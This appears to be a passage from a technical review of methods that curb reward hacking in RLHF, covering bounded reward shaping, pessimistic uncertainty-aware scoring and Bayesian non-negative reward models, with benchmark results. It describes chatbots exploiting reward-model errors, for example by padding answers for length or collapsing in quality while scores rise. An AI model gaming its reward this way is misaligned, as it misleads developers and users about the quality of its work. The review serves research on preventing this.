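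Further tests on another dataset compared PAR only with unshaped scores and DPO. With PPO and the larger Gemma2-9B, the unshaped run's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while PAR remained stable. With PPO and Qwen3-4B-Base, neither collapsed. With GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, unshaped scores did slightly better than PAR on Qwen3-4B-Base, with final win rates of about 84 and 81 percent. On Llama3.1-8B, also with GRPO, the final win rates were 52 percent for unshaped scores, 62 for PAR and 74 for DPO. DPO's implied reward has no bound, so a bound is evidently not necessary for good results on this kind of data.

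Two of the researchers checked 200 of the automated judgements by hand. They agreed with the judge about 75 percent of the time and with each other 78 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues concede that PAR hardly improves the best version of the chatbot produced during training. Its main benefit is that the chatbot stays good for longer as training continues, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

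### Reward models that report their uncertainty

Much of the work from 2026 tries to identify which scores are unreliable instead of compressing all the high ones. Hahami and colleagues replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores, which a developer could obtain by training several reward models. They then derive a pessimistic score,

−τ · ln E[exp(−r/τ)]

where E is the average over the distribution. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 and two give it −5. The plain average is 3. The pessimistic score is 2.0 if τ is 10 and −3.4 if τ is 1, and it approaches −5, the lowest of the ten, as τ shrinks. For a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortcut for small groups of models, but it can overshoot. In the example with τ at 1 it gives −5.9, lower than any of the ten scores.

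The pessimistic score protects against extreme positive hypotheses but not extreme negative ones. Let τ be 1, and suppose an answer's true score is 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance that it is a billion. The average is 1,000, but the pessimistic score is about a millionth. If the remote possibility is minus a billion instead, the average is −1,000 and the pessimistic score is almost minus a billion. A system that used this rule would therefore ignore improbable promises but give in to improbable threats. Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles for heavy-tailed distributions, but present no experiments. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model of this kind and uses it to stabilise GRPO. The model's score is the median, and its uncertainty is the width of a calibrated interval.

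Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many non-negative factors, so it cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. They credit their results largely to a prior that pushes most factors towards zero, which makes the model rely less on superficial features. With 40,000 training examples and a small base model, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 68.8 to 74.2 percent. On a set of difficult pairs, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. When they started from an already strong reward model, performance on a standard benchmark rose only from 93.1 to 93.6.

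The evidence that this makes better chatbots is mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two chatbots with their reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but averaging the individual results gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2. More than half of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two human experts preferred the trained version of the first chatbot 51 percent of the time and the original 31 percent.

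*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* instead keeps several dimensions of preference separate and monitors whether training exploits one of them. It argues that a single score can't reveal reward hacking, because the score keeps rising while quality falls. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cautions that each component a developer adds to the reward gives training something new to exploit. This caution applies to all these methods, including bounded curves.

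### What a bounded score limits

Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores one answer 50 points above the reference. Without shaping, that answer adds as much to the total reward as fifty answers with a lead of 1. Under PAR, it adds only about twice as much as a single answer with a lead of 1, because a lead of 50 raises the reward from 0.5 to almost 1, while a lead of 1 raises it to 0.73. The sigmoid also removes most of the incentive to pursue extreme scores. Even with τ at 0.005, training increases the probability of an answer with a lead of 10 by a factor only 3.8 times as large as for an answer with a lead of 5. Without the sigmoid, it would be about 10^434 times as large.

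A bound helps much less with small, recurring mistakes. If a reward model gives long answers 2 extra points, PAR still raises the reward of an otherwise average answer from 0.5 to 0.88, and the chatbot learns to write needlessly long answers. If Kwa and colleagues' measurements are typical, such mistakes are currently a bigger problem than rare, enormous ones.

Unlike a change of unit, PAR's curve also changes which gambles the training favours. Suppose one version of a chatbot always scores 1 above the reference, while another scores 10 above it half the time and 1 below it otherwise. The second has the higher average score (4.5 versus 1), but the first has the higher average under PAR (0.73 versus 0.63). This would be a serious distortion if the scores measured how much people benefit. The curve is a sensible precaution only because very high scores are often wrong.

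In Fu and colleagues' data, the reward model's predicted probability that an answer beats the reference tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, a lead of 1.4, and became less reliable above that. This is a reason to flatten the curve at high scores, but it comes from the reward model's errors and is not evidence about whether human preferences have a limit. A more accurate reward model would justify a curve that levels off later, even if people's preferences were the same.
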